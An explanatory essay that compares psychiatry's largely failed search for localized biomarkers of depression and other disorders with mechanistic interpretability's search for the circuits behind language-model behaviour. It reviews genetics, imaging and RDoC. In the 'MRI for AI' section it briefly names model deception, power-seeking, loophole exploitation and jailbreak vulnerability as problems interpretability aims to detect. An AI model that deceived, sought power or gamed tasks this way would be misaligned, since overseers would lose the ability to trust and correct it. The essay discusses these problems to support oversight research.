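# What psychiatry's trouble with reductive explanation implies for mechanistic interpretability

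## What would it mean to reduce a disorder or a model's behaviour to its parts?

Psychiatrists diagnose mental disorders such as schizophrenia and depression mainly from what patients report and how they behave. For decades researchers have searched for the genes, molecules and brain circuits responsible for these disorders, partly in the hope of finding biomarkers, which are biological measurements that indicate a disorder, its course or its response to treatment. For most disorders they have found none that clinicians can use.

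Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim for artificial neural networks. Its researchers look for the computations that produce a given behaviour inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, so nobody writes these computations by hand. Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

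Psychiatry's record with reductive explanation may help predict how interpretability will fare. How much it helps depends partly on what "reduction" means, because the word covers several claims that people tend to accept or reject together.

### Three claims inside "reductionism"

Reduction can refer to three claims. The compositional claim is that a mind or a model consists only of its parts. The explanatory claim is that the parts and their interactions account for what the whole does. The localization claim is that the explanation need name only a few of those parts.

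Hardly anyone disputes that a system is made up entirely of its parts. Philosophers call this claim ontological reduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes it as the default position among philosophers and biologists. For a language model the claim is nearly trivial, since a model is a very long list of numbers with instructions for combining them. But it explains little about how the system behaves. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that a whole model could in principle be written as one enormous mathematical function, and that this complete description would be useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a particular context.

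The argument is usually about explanation. A reductive explanation accounts for a behaviour or disorder wholly in terms of lower-level parts and their interactions. This is close to the philosopher William Wimsatt's definition, which Weiskopf adopts in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*. Psychiatrists have often defended the claim about composition when the dispute was about explanation. In *Psychiatry's problem with reductionism*, Roache describes how the neuroscientist Eric Kandel, who held that all mental states derive from brain states, defended himself at length against a social-science institute that objected to reducing people to their genes. The institute was attacking a claim about explanation that Kandel had not made. It also fell back on a form of mind–body dualism, though one can doubt that genes explain a person's life without being a dualist.

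Philosophers also discuss methodological reduction, the view that a system should be studied at the lowest possible level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these positions straightforwardly entails another. For example, a psychiatrist can believe that schizophrenia consists of brain events and still think it is a mistake to study only brains, because a patient's social environment directly affects relapse, as Roache notes.

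Reductive explanation does not require localization. Weiskopf counts localization among the working habits that strongly indicate a reductionist project but do not define one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, and it allows that the parts may have no clearly separate locations. One of its examples is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb it. Each step is mechanistic, but the warming can't be attributed to any small group of molecules.

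Weiskopf himself would resist stretching the word "part" that far. He argues that if any scattered pattern of activity counts as a part, the claim that the brain works by mechanisms can no longer be wrong. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for episodes and for one's own life, but he points to brain-imaging evidence that retrieving all three draws on a common network that includes the left hippocampus. What a brain region contributes also depends on what other regions are doing and on the task as a whole. The more an explanation must include such outside factors, the less reductive he thinks it is. This dependence is a more serious difficulty than a large number of parts, because it puts reductive explanation itself in doubt.

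### What is inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The dominant architecture is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. The running value of the vector is known as the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some normalization steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the layer like this:

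- after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x)
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Because the blocks only ever add, researchers can break a model's final prediction down into contributions from individual components.

An attention block contains many attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one position in the text to another. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and others determine what to copy from them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads. On the input "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and the token that came after it, which makes "B" the likely continuation. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector to it. Activations are the values that components take on for a particular input.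 A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei describes one that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates an internal representation of Texas, and that representation, together with "capital", activates one of Austin.

Single neurons are rarely so easy to interpret. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning the features to nearly perpendicular directions in the space of possible activations. Researchers call this superposition. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, and it can involve thousands of neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things.

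### How researchers look for the parts that matter

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision that found the same gap in brains. Researchers could decode the category of a seen object from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it.

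To find out what the model uses, one has to intervene. In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to an average value and measure the effect on the model's performance. In activation patching, they replace an activation with the corresponding one from another run. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2022 experiment on how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenters first added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time from a clean run and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. The states that recovered the most were in MLP blocks at the position of the words "Space Needle" and in later attention blocks at the end of the sentence.

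Interventions can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to the damage. Hu and colleagues report that briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain makes its singing break down at once, but that the bird recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. In language models, later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, to a degree that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's own contribution with the adjustments downstream.

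Steering means changing behaviour by adding a direction to a model's activations or removing it. Anthropic once amplified a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge inside a Claude model, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The directions for such experiments often come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of candidate features, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the vector has dimensions. Its training minimizes

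‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|aⱼ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the vector x, aⱼ is the strength of feature j, and λ sets how heavily the training penalizes using many features. With this method Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. The dictionary is not unique, however. Hu and colleagues note that autoencoders trained independently on the same model can yield different individual features, although the broader subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A list of features is therefore partly a product of the instrument.

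### Localized, population-level and relational explanations

A localized explanation is a reductive explanation that names a small set of parts, such as a few attention heads, neurons or brain regions. For example, a lamp goes dark because its filament has snapped, and replacing the bulb brings the light back. The Space Needle result has roughly this form.

A population-level explanation appeals to a pattern over many elements. The pressure in a car tyre, for example, comes from many molecules striking the rubber, and replacing any million of them with others would not change it. In a language model, the elements may be the units inside one network, so an explanation that cites a direction across thousands of neurons is population-level, even though a researcher can write that direction as a single vector. The elements may also be many runs, copies or separately trained models. A chatbot's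 rate of dangerous answers, say three runs in a hundred, is a property of the whole set of runs.

A relational explanation accounts for a disorder or behaviour by how states affect one another, or by how a system and its surroundings affect each other. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl, yet a technician who tests each device alone will find nothing wrong with either. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) describes the best-known explanation of this kind in psychiatry, which treats symptoms as "mutually reinforcing elements" whose interactions constitute the disorder. Gambling addiction illustrates the role of surroundings. Roache reports the view of the philosophers George Graham and Owen Flanagan that a gambling addict's brain is working as it should biologically. On their view, the gambler's environment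 exploits a generally useful way of learning from rewards, and one recognizes a disorder only by looking at the gambler's relationships and finances.

These kinds can overlap, and they have different implications for reduction. An account that explains a model's behaviour by thousands of its neurons is as reductive as one that explains it by three. An account in which insomnia and worry worsen each other is not reductive as it stands, because neither symptom is a lower-level part of the other.

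Which kind fits a given behaviour is an empirical matter. Hu and colleagues complain that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method produced a result, and propose testing the neighbouring levels as well. Their evidence points to different levels in different systems. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode the features of a task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding those individually selective for them. In an artificial vision network, a different group found single interpretable units whose manipulation changed the output.

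### "MRI for AI"

In interpretability's best-known medical comparison, Amodei's essay sets the goal of building the analogue of a "highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models. This "brain scan" would be likely to find a wide range of problems, and he describes using it as a doctor might, to diagnose a problem, prescribe a treatment, and then scan again to see how the treatment is going. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal is to detect most model problems by 2027.

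The problems Amodei lists include tendencies to lie or deceive, the pursuit of power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would otherwise refuse. These are alignment-relevant behaviours, meaning they bear on whether a model acts as its developers and users intend and avoids serious harm. Other examples are refusing harmful requests, exploiting loopholes in a task, and emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow harmful data. Deception is the strongest reason to look inside a model. Amodei remarks that questioning a model about its honesty is a bit like trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

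Scanning a model for deception still requires a definition of deception. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list as open questions what deception is and whether current models have the cognitive states it requires. Psychiatry has a similar problem. Roache observes that even a purely biological account of schizophrenia must be judged by patients' experiences and behaviour. If it classified people with none of the usual symptoms as schizophrenic, it would be an account of something else. Likewise, an internal marker of deception has to be checked against deceptive behaviour at some point, however little one trusts any single answer the model gives.

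Amodei had compared models to psychiatric patients in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. He said one can look at a person's MRI and "predict above random chance whether they're a psychopath". He told the story of a neuroscientist who studied such scans, looked at his own, and discovered that he was a psychopath. People who knew him were not surprised. The model to fear, Amodei said, would likewise be "charming on the surface, very goal oriented, and very dark on the inside".

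Whatever brain imaging has found about psychopathy, a test that performs "above random chance" can still misjudge a great many individuals. Amodei did not rest his case on that standard. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, had just asked whether interpretability was like sending out microeconomists to study restaurants, tourism and bakeries, and then finding that nobody could say whether a recession was coming. Amodei replied that the hope was to see a model's broad features without understanding every detail, but that nobody knew for sure whether this was possible. He then said that researchers should not merely compare scans of dangerous models with other scans, since the field aimed to find the underlying principles and circuits.

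He was describing two projects, finding a marker that correlates with trouble and explaining what produces it. Neither requires the trouble to be confined to a few parts, because a marker could be a pattern across an entire network and the circuit that produces the trouble can be large.

### The argument from psychiatry

The case against localized explanation in language models can now take a definite form.

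1. Psychiatry looked for localized causes of mental disorders and, for most disorders, failed to find them.
2. It failed for reasons R.
3. R also holds for language models.
4. Therefore localized explanations of alignment-relevant behaviour will fail as well.

R is a placeholder, and candidates for it include diagnoses that lump different conditions together, many causes that each have a small effect, multiple realization (the same higher-level state arising from different lower-level arrangements in different cases), symptoms that sustain one another, and instruments too crude to study a living brain.

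The first two premises are only about psychiatry, so any conclusion about language models depends on the third. An obvious reason to doubt it is that, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, researchers can study neural networks with a rigor that is impossible for the human brain, because they can intervene on the causes directly. With access to a model's weights, a researcher can record every activation, run the same input again, delete one attention head and put it back. If psychiatry failed mainly because nobody could do such things to patients, its failure predicts little about interpretability. But if it failed because most disorders have no small set of causes, better instruments would only have shown this sooner, and localization would also fail in language models with a similar causal structure.

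The search for reductive explanations in psychiatry probably failed for a mixture of reasons, some of which apply to interpretability and some of which don't. If so, the argument works only if the reasons that apply were enough by themselves to make the search fail.

Even a sound version of the argument would apply only to localized explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott call mechanistic interpretability "reductionist", and Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, none more real than the rest. That reply is a fair answer to a complaint about levels, and it leaves room for a population-level account of deception, but it does not settle whether an account at any level will be short. There is also no reason to expect the same answer for every alignment-relevant behaviour. Refusing a request for bomb-making instructions and keeping up a lie over a long conversation may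 differ as much in their causes as two disorders do, so the third premise needs checking separately for each behaviour.

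## What did the search for psychiatric biomarkers find?

The first premise of the argument from psychiatry is that researchers looked for localized causes of mental disorders and mostly did not find them. The evidence comes mainly from genetic and brain-imaging studies. Both have found real biological differences between people with and without a diagnosis, but the differences are small and involve a great many genes or much of the brain. Depression is the best-documented case.

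### Candidate genes

Depression runs in families. Twin studies put its heritability at about 37%, meaning genetic differences account for roughly that share of the variation in people's liability to it. In the 1990s researchers had no cheap way to read variants across the whole genome, so they picked single genes they had some biological reason to suspect. The most popular was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells and that many antidepressants block. A stretch of DNA in this gene's control region, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and researchers checked whether either was more common in depressed people.

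Early studies reported links, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation. They reported that stressful life events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short version of the gene, so a study that ignored stress could miss the gene's effect. Researchers had cited that paper more than 8,000 times by July 2018. The review *The Genetics of Major Depression* reported that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, and that few groups agreed with each other.

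*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) cites a review of 103 studies of gene–environment interactions published between 2000 and 2009. The median study had 345 participants. Results were statistically significant for 96% of the novel findings but only 27% of the replication attempts, and the replications that found no effect tended to be larger. Chance results would produce this pattern if researchers published mostly the positive ones.

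Border and colleagues then tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They registered their analyses in advance and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, much larger than those in the earlier studies. They tried several definitions of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to the severity of current symptoms, and several kinds of adversity. They found no clear evidence that any of the most-studied variants was linked to depression, alone or in combination with adversity. As a set, the 18 genes had no stronger association with depression than other genes did. Childhood trauma, however, multiplied the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by about 1.66, and a person's version of 5-HTTLPR made no detectable difference to that effect.

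Defenders of candidate genes had argued that very large studies measure depression too crudely to detect such effects. Border and colleagues simulated measurement errors and found that, even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports, their study would almost certainly have detected any effect large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect. The older findings were therefore very probably false positives. Pooling the older studies had not exposed the problem, presumably because publication bias affects pooled analyses too. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists seven genes that had reached significance in such analyses. Five of them were among the 18, and none of the five was supported.

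In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Border calls the search for a single gene or a handful of genes that determine depression "doomed to fail". His co-author Matthew Keller adds that depression is still heritable, through very many variants, each with a tiny effect.

### Genome-wide studies

Keller's picture comes from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers compare millions of common genetic variants in people with and without a disorder, without choosing a gene in advance. Because they make so many comparisons, they normally accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

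The largest such study of depression, Adams and colleagues' *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), combined data from 29 countries on 688,808 people with major depression and more than 4.3 million without it. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome. To see how well genetic variants together predict depression, the researchers gave each person a polygenic score, which is the sum of the person's variants weighted by their effect sizes. They tested the score on people whose data they had not used to estimate the weights. In people of European ancestry, it explained 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression. The odds of depression were nearly five times as high in the tenth of people with the highest scores as in the tenth with the lowest. Yet when a depressed person and a healthy person are picked at random, the depressed person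 has the higher score only 62.5% of the time. In the largest African-ancestry sample, the score did not predict depression.

More participants would improve the score only modestly. Adams and colleagues estimate that all common variants together account for about 8.4% of the variation in liability, and their score already captures around 69% of that.

One of the old candidate genes, DRD2, did turn up again. It codes for a dopamine receptor, and Border and colleagues had found a significant result for it in one of their two datasets. When Adams and colleagues added up the evidence gene by gene, DRD2 had the strongest result, but 1,568 of the 18,737 genes they examined passed the same test. Researchers had been reasonable to suspect a dopamine gene, but wrong to expect a few such genes to account for much of the risk.

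Results this diffuse can still be informative about biology. The associations that Adams and colleagues found are concentrated in genes active in nerve cells and in genes whose products existing antidepressants target. They also point to drugs that might be worth trying for depression, such as pregabalin, which doctors prescribe for pain and anxiety. This explanation is a population-level pattern over thousands of variants, and it may lead to treatments even though no single variant is very informative about any patient.

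Studies of narrower groups have so far had similar results. *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens* (Gray, 2026) reports on a December 2026 study of 106,684 people whose depression began in adolescence or early adulthood. The researchers found 66 associated variants in 19 regions. They linked these to 56 genes, 38 of which showed some evidence of differing from the findings for depression at all ages, so the early-onset form may be partly distinct. But the genetic scores explained only a small part of the differences in risk, and the researchers say genetic testing cannot yet reliably predict which teenagers will become depressed. One of them, Alex Kwong, hopes doctors will eventually use such scores to direct prevention, since the variants had some predictive power in several independent populations.

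The genetic findings also don't follow the boundaries between diagnoses. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (Grotzinger et al., 2025) analysed data on just over a million cases. Five statistical factors accounted for an average of about two thirds of each disorder's genetic variance. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder make up one factor, and depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder make up another. The researchers found very few regions of the genome specific to one disorder within either group. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders*, a 2026 study of 11 disorders, found a genetic correlation of 0.90 between anxiety and depression, compared with an average of 0.29 across all pairs.

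A factor of this kind summarizes correlations and need not correspond to any one process in the body. The genetic influences that the 14 disorders share involve very general processes, such as the regulation of when genes are active. The clearest exceptions are in addiction. Alcohol-use disorder is specifically associated with the genes for enzymes that break down alcohol, and nicotine dependence with genes for the receptors that nicotine binds to. In these cases we can say what the gene does and why it would matter, but researchers also have an obvious place to look when an addiction involves a particular substance.

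### Brain scans

Imaging researchers went through a similar correction some years after the geneticists. To study individual differences, they typically scan a group of people and correlate some feature of the brain with a trait or with symptoms. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, put the median sample in neuroimaging at about 25 people. They used three datasets with around 50,000 people in total to find out how strong such correlations are.

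Their main analysis covered 3,928 children aged nine and ten who kept still enough in the scanner. The researchers measured the thickness of the cortex and functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together while a person rests. They correlated both with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01, and only 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in the other half of the sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

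A study of 25 people is too small to measure effects of this size. The 99% confidence interval around a correlation extends 0.52 in either direction at that sample size, so two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions by chance. Only greatly inflated correlations reach significance, and significant results tend to get published. A stricter significance threshold makes the inflation worse because only even larger correlations pass it. About 5% of significant findings replicated in a second sample of the same size when studies had fewer than 500 participants, compared with 25% when they had nearly 2,000.

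Scan noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak associations between cortical thickness and mental health. Repeated measurements of cortical thickness correlate above 0.96, and the questionnaire on children's mental health has a reliability of 0.94, so removing the remaining noise would barely change the results. Functional connectivity is less reliable, at between 0.39 and 0.79 depending on the dataset, which leaves some room for improvement. Even a reliable scan can miss important differences between neurons, because it averages over hundreds of thousands of them. Marek and colleagues leave open whether biology, the way researchers measure behaviour, or the physics of MRI limits the associations.

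Researchers also dispute whether these studies need thousands of participants. Marek and colleagues got stronger results by combining many brain features into one prediction. The best prediction, for a measure of acquired knowledge, correlated 0.39 with the real scores, though predictions of mental-health symptoms were weaker. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that such combined models can replicate in moderate samples. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, add that a better design can partly substitute for a larger sample. Marek and colleagues agree that small samples are often enough when researchers follow the same person over time or intervene on the brain. These arguments concern how to detect an association reliably, and a reliable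 association can still be weak.

Most of the children in that analysis were not psychiatric patients, but a comparison of depressed patients with healthy people also found small differences. In *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depression Across Neuroimaging Modalities* (2022), Nils Winter and colleagues compared 861 patients with 948 healthy people on several kinds of scan. For each kind, they picked the single measure that differed most between the groups. Even on these measures, the two groups' distributions overlapped by 87% to 95%, and the measures classified people correctly 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

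Single measures might miss a pattern spread over the whole brain. Winter and colleagues looked for such patterns in a 2024 follow-up on largely the same participants, *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*. They trained about four million machine-learning models on the scans, and average accuracy ranged from 48% to 62% depending on the data and the method. Neither combining types of scan nor simulating perfectly reliable measurements helped. So the trouble in depression is not only that researchers looked for one region instead of a pattern.

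### Why a real group difference may not diagnose anyone

A difference between groups can be beyond doubt and still be nearly useless for telling individuals apart. Suppose that some brain measure follows a normal distribution in patients and in healthy controls, with the same standard deviation σ, and that the patients' average is higher by d standard deviations. Pick one patient and one control at random. The difference between their scores also follows a normal distribution, with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of the two scores add. The chance that the patient scores higher is therefore

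Φ(dσ / σ√2) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If a clinician instead calls everyone above the midpoint between the two averages a patient, the share of each group that she gets right is Φ(d/2).

| Group difference d | Chance that a random patient outscores a random control | Share classified correctly at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
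| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 69% |
| 2.56 | 96% | 90% |

With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of d = 0.2 would typically give a p-value below 1 in 100,000, leaving no reasonable doubt that the difference was real. But a clinician who used it to tell the groups apart would still be wrong 46% of the time.

The published results fit this calculation. The largest difference Winter and colleagues found in 2022 corresponds to a d of about 0.26, for which the formula gives 55% correct. Adams and colleagues report 62.5% for their polygenic score, which corresponds to a d of about 0.45.

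Screening is harder still, because most people do not have the disorder. If 150 of 1,000 people are depressed, a test with d = 0.5 and a cutoff that only 5% of healthy people exceed will flag about 43 healthy people and 19 depressed ones. It will miss the other 131 depressed people. *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders*, a review of the field, requires that a biomarker predict at the level of the individual before clinicians act on it. Tests with effects of this size do not meet that requirement.

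Amodei's remark that an MRI can identify psychopaths above random chance would likewise be true with a d of only 0.2. The evidence for a distinctive psychopathic brain is also less consistent than its reputation suggests. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues, in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), compared the original studies of brain structure in psychopathy with later reviews of them. Null findings made up a much smaller share of the results cited in the reviews than of those reported in the original studies. Jalava and colleagues conclude that this literature should not yet inform claims about psychopaths' neurobiology, especially in court.

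### Subtypes of depression

Small average differences might also have a more hopeful explanation. If depression is several conditions under one name, each with its own brain abnormality, averaging over all patients would hide those abnormalities.

Andrew Drysdale and colleagues seemed to have shown this in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2017). They selected the connections between brain regions that correlated with patients' symptoms, found combinations of these connections that correlated with combinations of symptoms, and used those combinations to group the patients. They reported four "biotypes", which they could distinguish from healthy controls with 82% to 93% sensitivity and specificity. The biotypes also differed in how well patients responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

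In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Richard Dinga and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 other patients. They too found high correlations between connections and symptoms. But the procedure first selects, from a very large number of connections, those that correlate with symptoms in the same data, which produces high correlations even from noise. When they accounted for this selection, the correlations were no longer significant. The clustering algorithm also returns groups when the data contain none, and the groups it found in these patients were no more distinct than those. The result removes much of the reason to believe in the four biotypes, but it does not prove that they are unreal, because the sample was small and included patients with anxiety disorders.

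Later work has tried to avoid this problem. In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024), Leonardo Tozzi and colleagues scored 801 patients on brain circuits they had chosen beforehand from earlier research. They reported six types, which differed in symptoms, performance on cognitive tests and response to some treatments. These are again average differences between groups, so the types will be useful in the clinic only if they predict outcomes for individual new patients.

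### Where things stood in 2026

Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), conceded in his 2014 article *The NIMH Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Project* that his field had no "rigorously tested, reproducible, clinically actionable biomarkers for any psychiatric disorder". Little has changed for diagnosis since then. *Where are the biomarkers in psychiatry?* (2026), an announcement from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ECNP), describes psychiatry as almost the only field of medicine that does not use biomarkers for diagnosis. The college is building a free public database of biomarker research on anxiety, depression and psychosis, in a 30-month project with funding from the charity Wellcome. The project's organizers complain that the research is fragmented and that researchers cannot easily see what others have tried and what went wrong.

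Defenders of the biomarker programme think its problem is a lack of validation. *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* (Kuntz, 2026) summarizes the case that a task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology made in September. Its members included university and industry researchers, NIMH scientists and staff of the US Food and Drug Administration. The task force argues that psychiatry has plenty of promising signals, but very few have become validated tools because researchers lack common definitions, standard methods of analysis and independent tests. It wants researchers to test candidates on existing large datasets before starting expensive trials, and to share negative results. The position paper's lead author, Sahib Khalsa, judges a biomarker by whether knowing the result would lead a clinician to a better decision.

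This is not very convincing as an account of diagnosis, because under good standards the signals have mostly turned out to be smaller than people had thought. Depression genetics already has shared data, strict statistical standards and millions of participants, yet the resulting score ranks a patient above a healthy person only 62.5% of the time. Winter and colleagues could not separate patients from healthy people even with a large cohort. When Dinga and colleagues tested the 2017 biotypes independently, the evidence for them weakened.

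The task force makes a better case for using biomarkers in treatment. A measure that cannot tell depressed people from healthy ones might still show which patients a particular drug will help, or whether the drug is reaching its target in the brain. Researchers have put far less effort into testing this at scale. Companies can already use biomarkers this way in drug trials without a lengthy approval process, which the task force thinks many people misunderstand.

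The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, is still organized mainly around clusters of symptoms that experts have agreed on, as Lavretsky, Jeste and Eyre (2026) note in *What Makes Us Human?*, a commentary on the manual's future. They say the era of "one neurotransmitter, one gene, one drug, one disorder" is over. They would like the next edition to include neurobiology, but alongside trauma, relationships, culture and social circumstances, so diagnosis would not rest on blood tests and scans alone.

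Insel had partly blamed the manual. He warned that researchers might never find a biomarker for any diagnosis based on symptoms, because nobody had designed these categories to match biology. If he was right, much of the search had been for markers of things that are not biological units. NIMH responded by having researchers study dimensions of function instead.

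## Did changing the categories help?

Insel argued against the DSM by comparing psychiatry with cardiology. In *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), a post on his director's blog, he asked readers to imagine doctors giving up on electrocardiograms because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. Chest pain can come from the heart, the stomach or a strained muscle, so a good test for heart disease will look like a bad test for chest pain. Insel thought psychiatrists had been making this mistake for decades by rejecting any biomarker that failed to detect a DSM diagnosis.

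A bad category could hide a good marker. Suppose that one depressed patient in five has a condition that raises some brain measure by two standard deviations, and that the measure is normal in the other four. The average patient would then differ from the average healthy person by only 0.4 standard deviations, about as weak as the effects researchers have found. Yet the same measure would correctly distinguish the patients with the condition from healthy people about 84% of the time. A label such as "deception" could likewise hide several mechanisms in a language model.

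This argument can excuse any failed marker, since a marker that doesn't detect depression might detect some condition nobody has named yet. Cardiologists could check the electrocardiogram against other evidence of heart disease. Psychiatrists who use the argument have to find the better grouping and show that the marker works for it.

### 227 ways to be depressed

There is at least no doubt that the diagnosis of major depression covers very different patients. The DSM lists nine symptoms: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in appetite or weight, a change in sleep, agitation or slowness, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death. A patient needs at least five of them over the same two weeks, and one must be low mood or loss of interest. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* gives a formula for the number of ways to have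 at least K symptoms out of N:

S(N, K) = Σ N! / (k!(N − k)!), summed from k = K to k = N

There are 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256 combinations of five or more of the nine symptoms. In 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of these, the symptoms come only from the seven other than low mood and loss of interest. Excluding those leaves 227 combinations that qualify.

Most of the 227 symptom combinations that qualify as major depression occur in practice. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* cites a study by Zimmerman and colleagues, who found 170 of them among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients. The count of 227 treats opposites as the same symptom, because either insomnia or oversleeping meets the sleep criterion. Counting such opposites separately gives roughly 1,000 combinations, according to *Depression sum-scores don't add up*. One patient might have low mood, weight loss,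 insomnia, agitation and guilt. Another might have lost interest in everything, sleep twelve hours a night, feel exhausted, struggle to concentrate and think about death. Both have major depression, but the only criterion they both meet is the one about sleep, which the first meets through insomnia and the second through oversleeping.

This doesn't prove that their depressions have different causes, since one virus can give one person a cough and another a headache. The DSM also recognizes subtypes of depression, but these don't divide patients cleanly either. *Trees in the Forest of Depression* (2026) reports that a third of people who meet the criteria for one subtype also meet those for another.

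Research on psychosis provides better evidence that the labels mix unlike cases. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 28% of patients with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people on cognitive measures, although many psychiatrists regard schizophrenia as a disorder of severe cognitive impairment. In the same study, 46% of patients with psychotic bipolar disorder, which psychiatrists usually classify as a mood disorder, had moderate or severe impairments. A researcher who looked for the biology of cognitive impairment by comparing schizophrenia patients with healthy people would include many patients without the impairment and leave out many who have it.

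In a commentary in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, the psychiatrist Michael First thought the DSM's categories were "at least partly to blame" for the failure to find biomarkers, but he attributed most of the lack of progress to the problem being far more complex than researchers had expected.

### How RDoC works

NIMH created its alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), in 2010. Researchers who follow RDoC start from a function that every brain performs, such as responding to a reward, and study how it varies between people, from normal to severely abnormal. These functions are called constructs, and related constructs form a domain. *Six Years of Research on the National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Initiative* lists the original five domains: Negative Valence Systems (reactions to threats and other unpleasant things),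 Positive Valence Systems (reactions to rewards), Cognitive Systems, Social Processes, and Arousal and Regulatory Systems. NIMH later added Sensorimotor Systems.

Researchers can measure each construct in seven ways, which RDoC calls units of analysis: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. NIMH drew this as a grid, with constructs as rows and units as columns. To study reward, a researcher might scan people while they wait to find out whether they have won money, and also ask them how much they enjoy things. Sanislow (2025) writes in *The research domain criteria (RDoC) project as a biological framework* that the independent variables are "mechanisms, not diagnoses".

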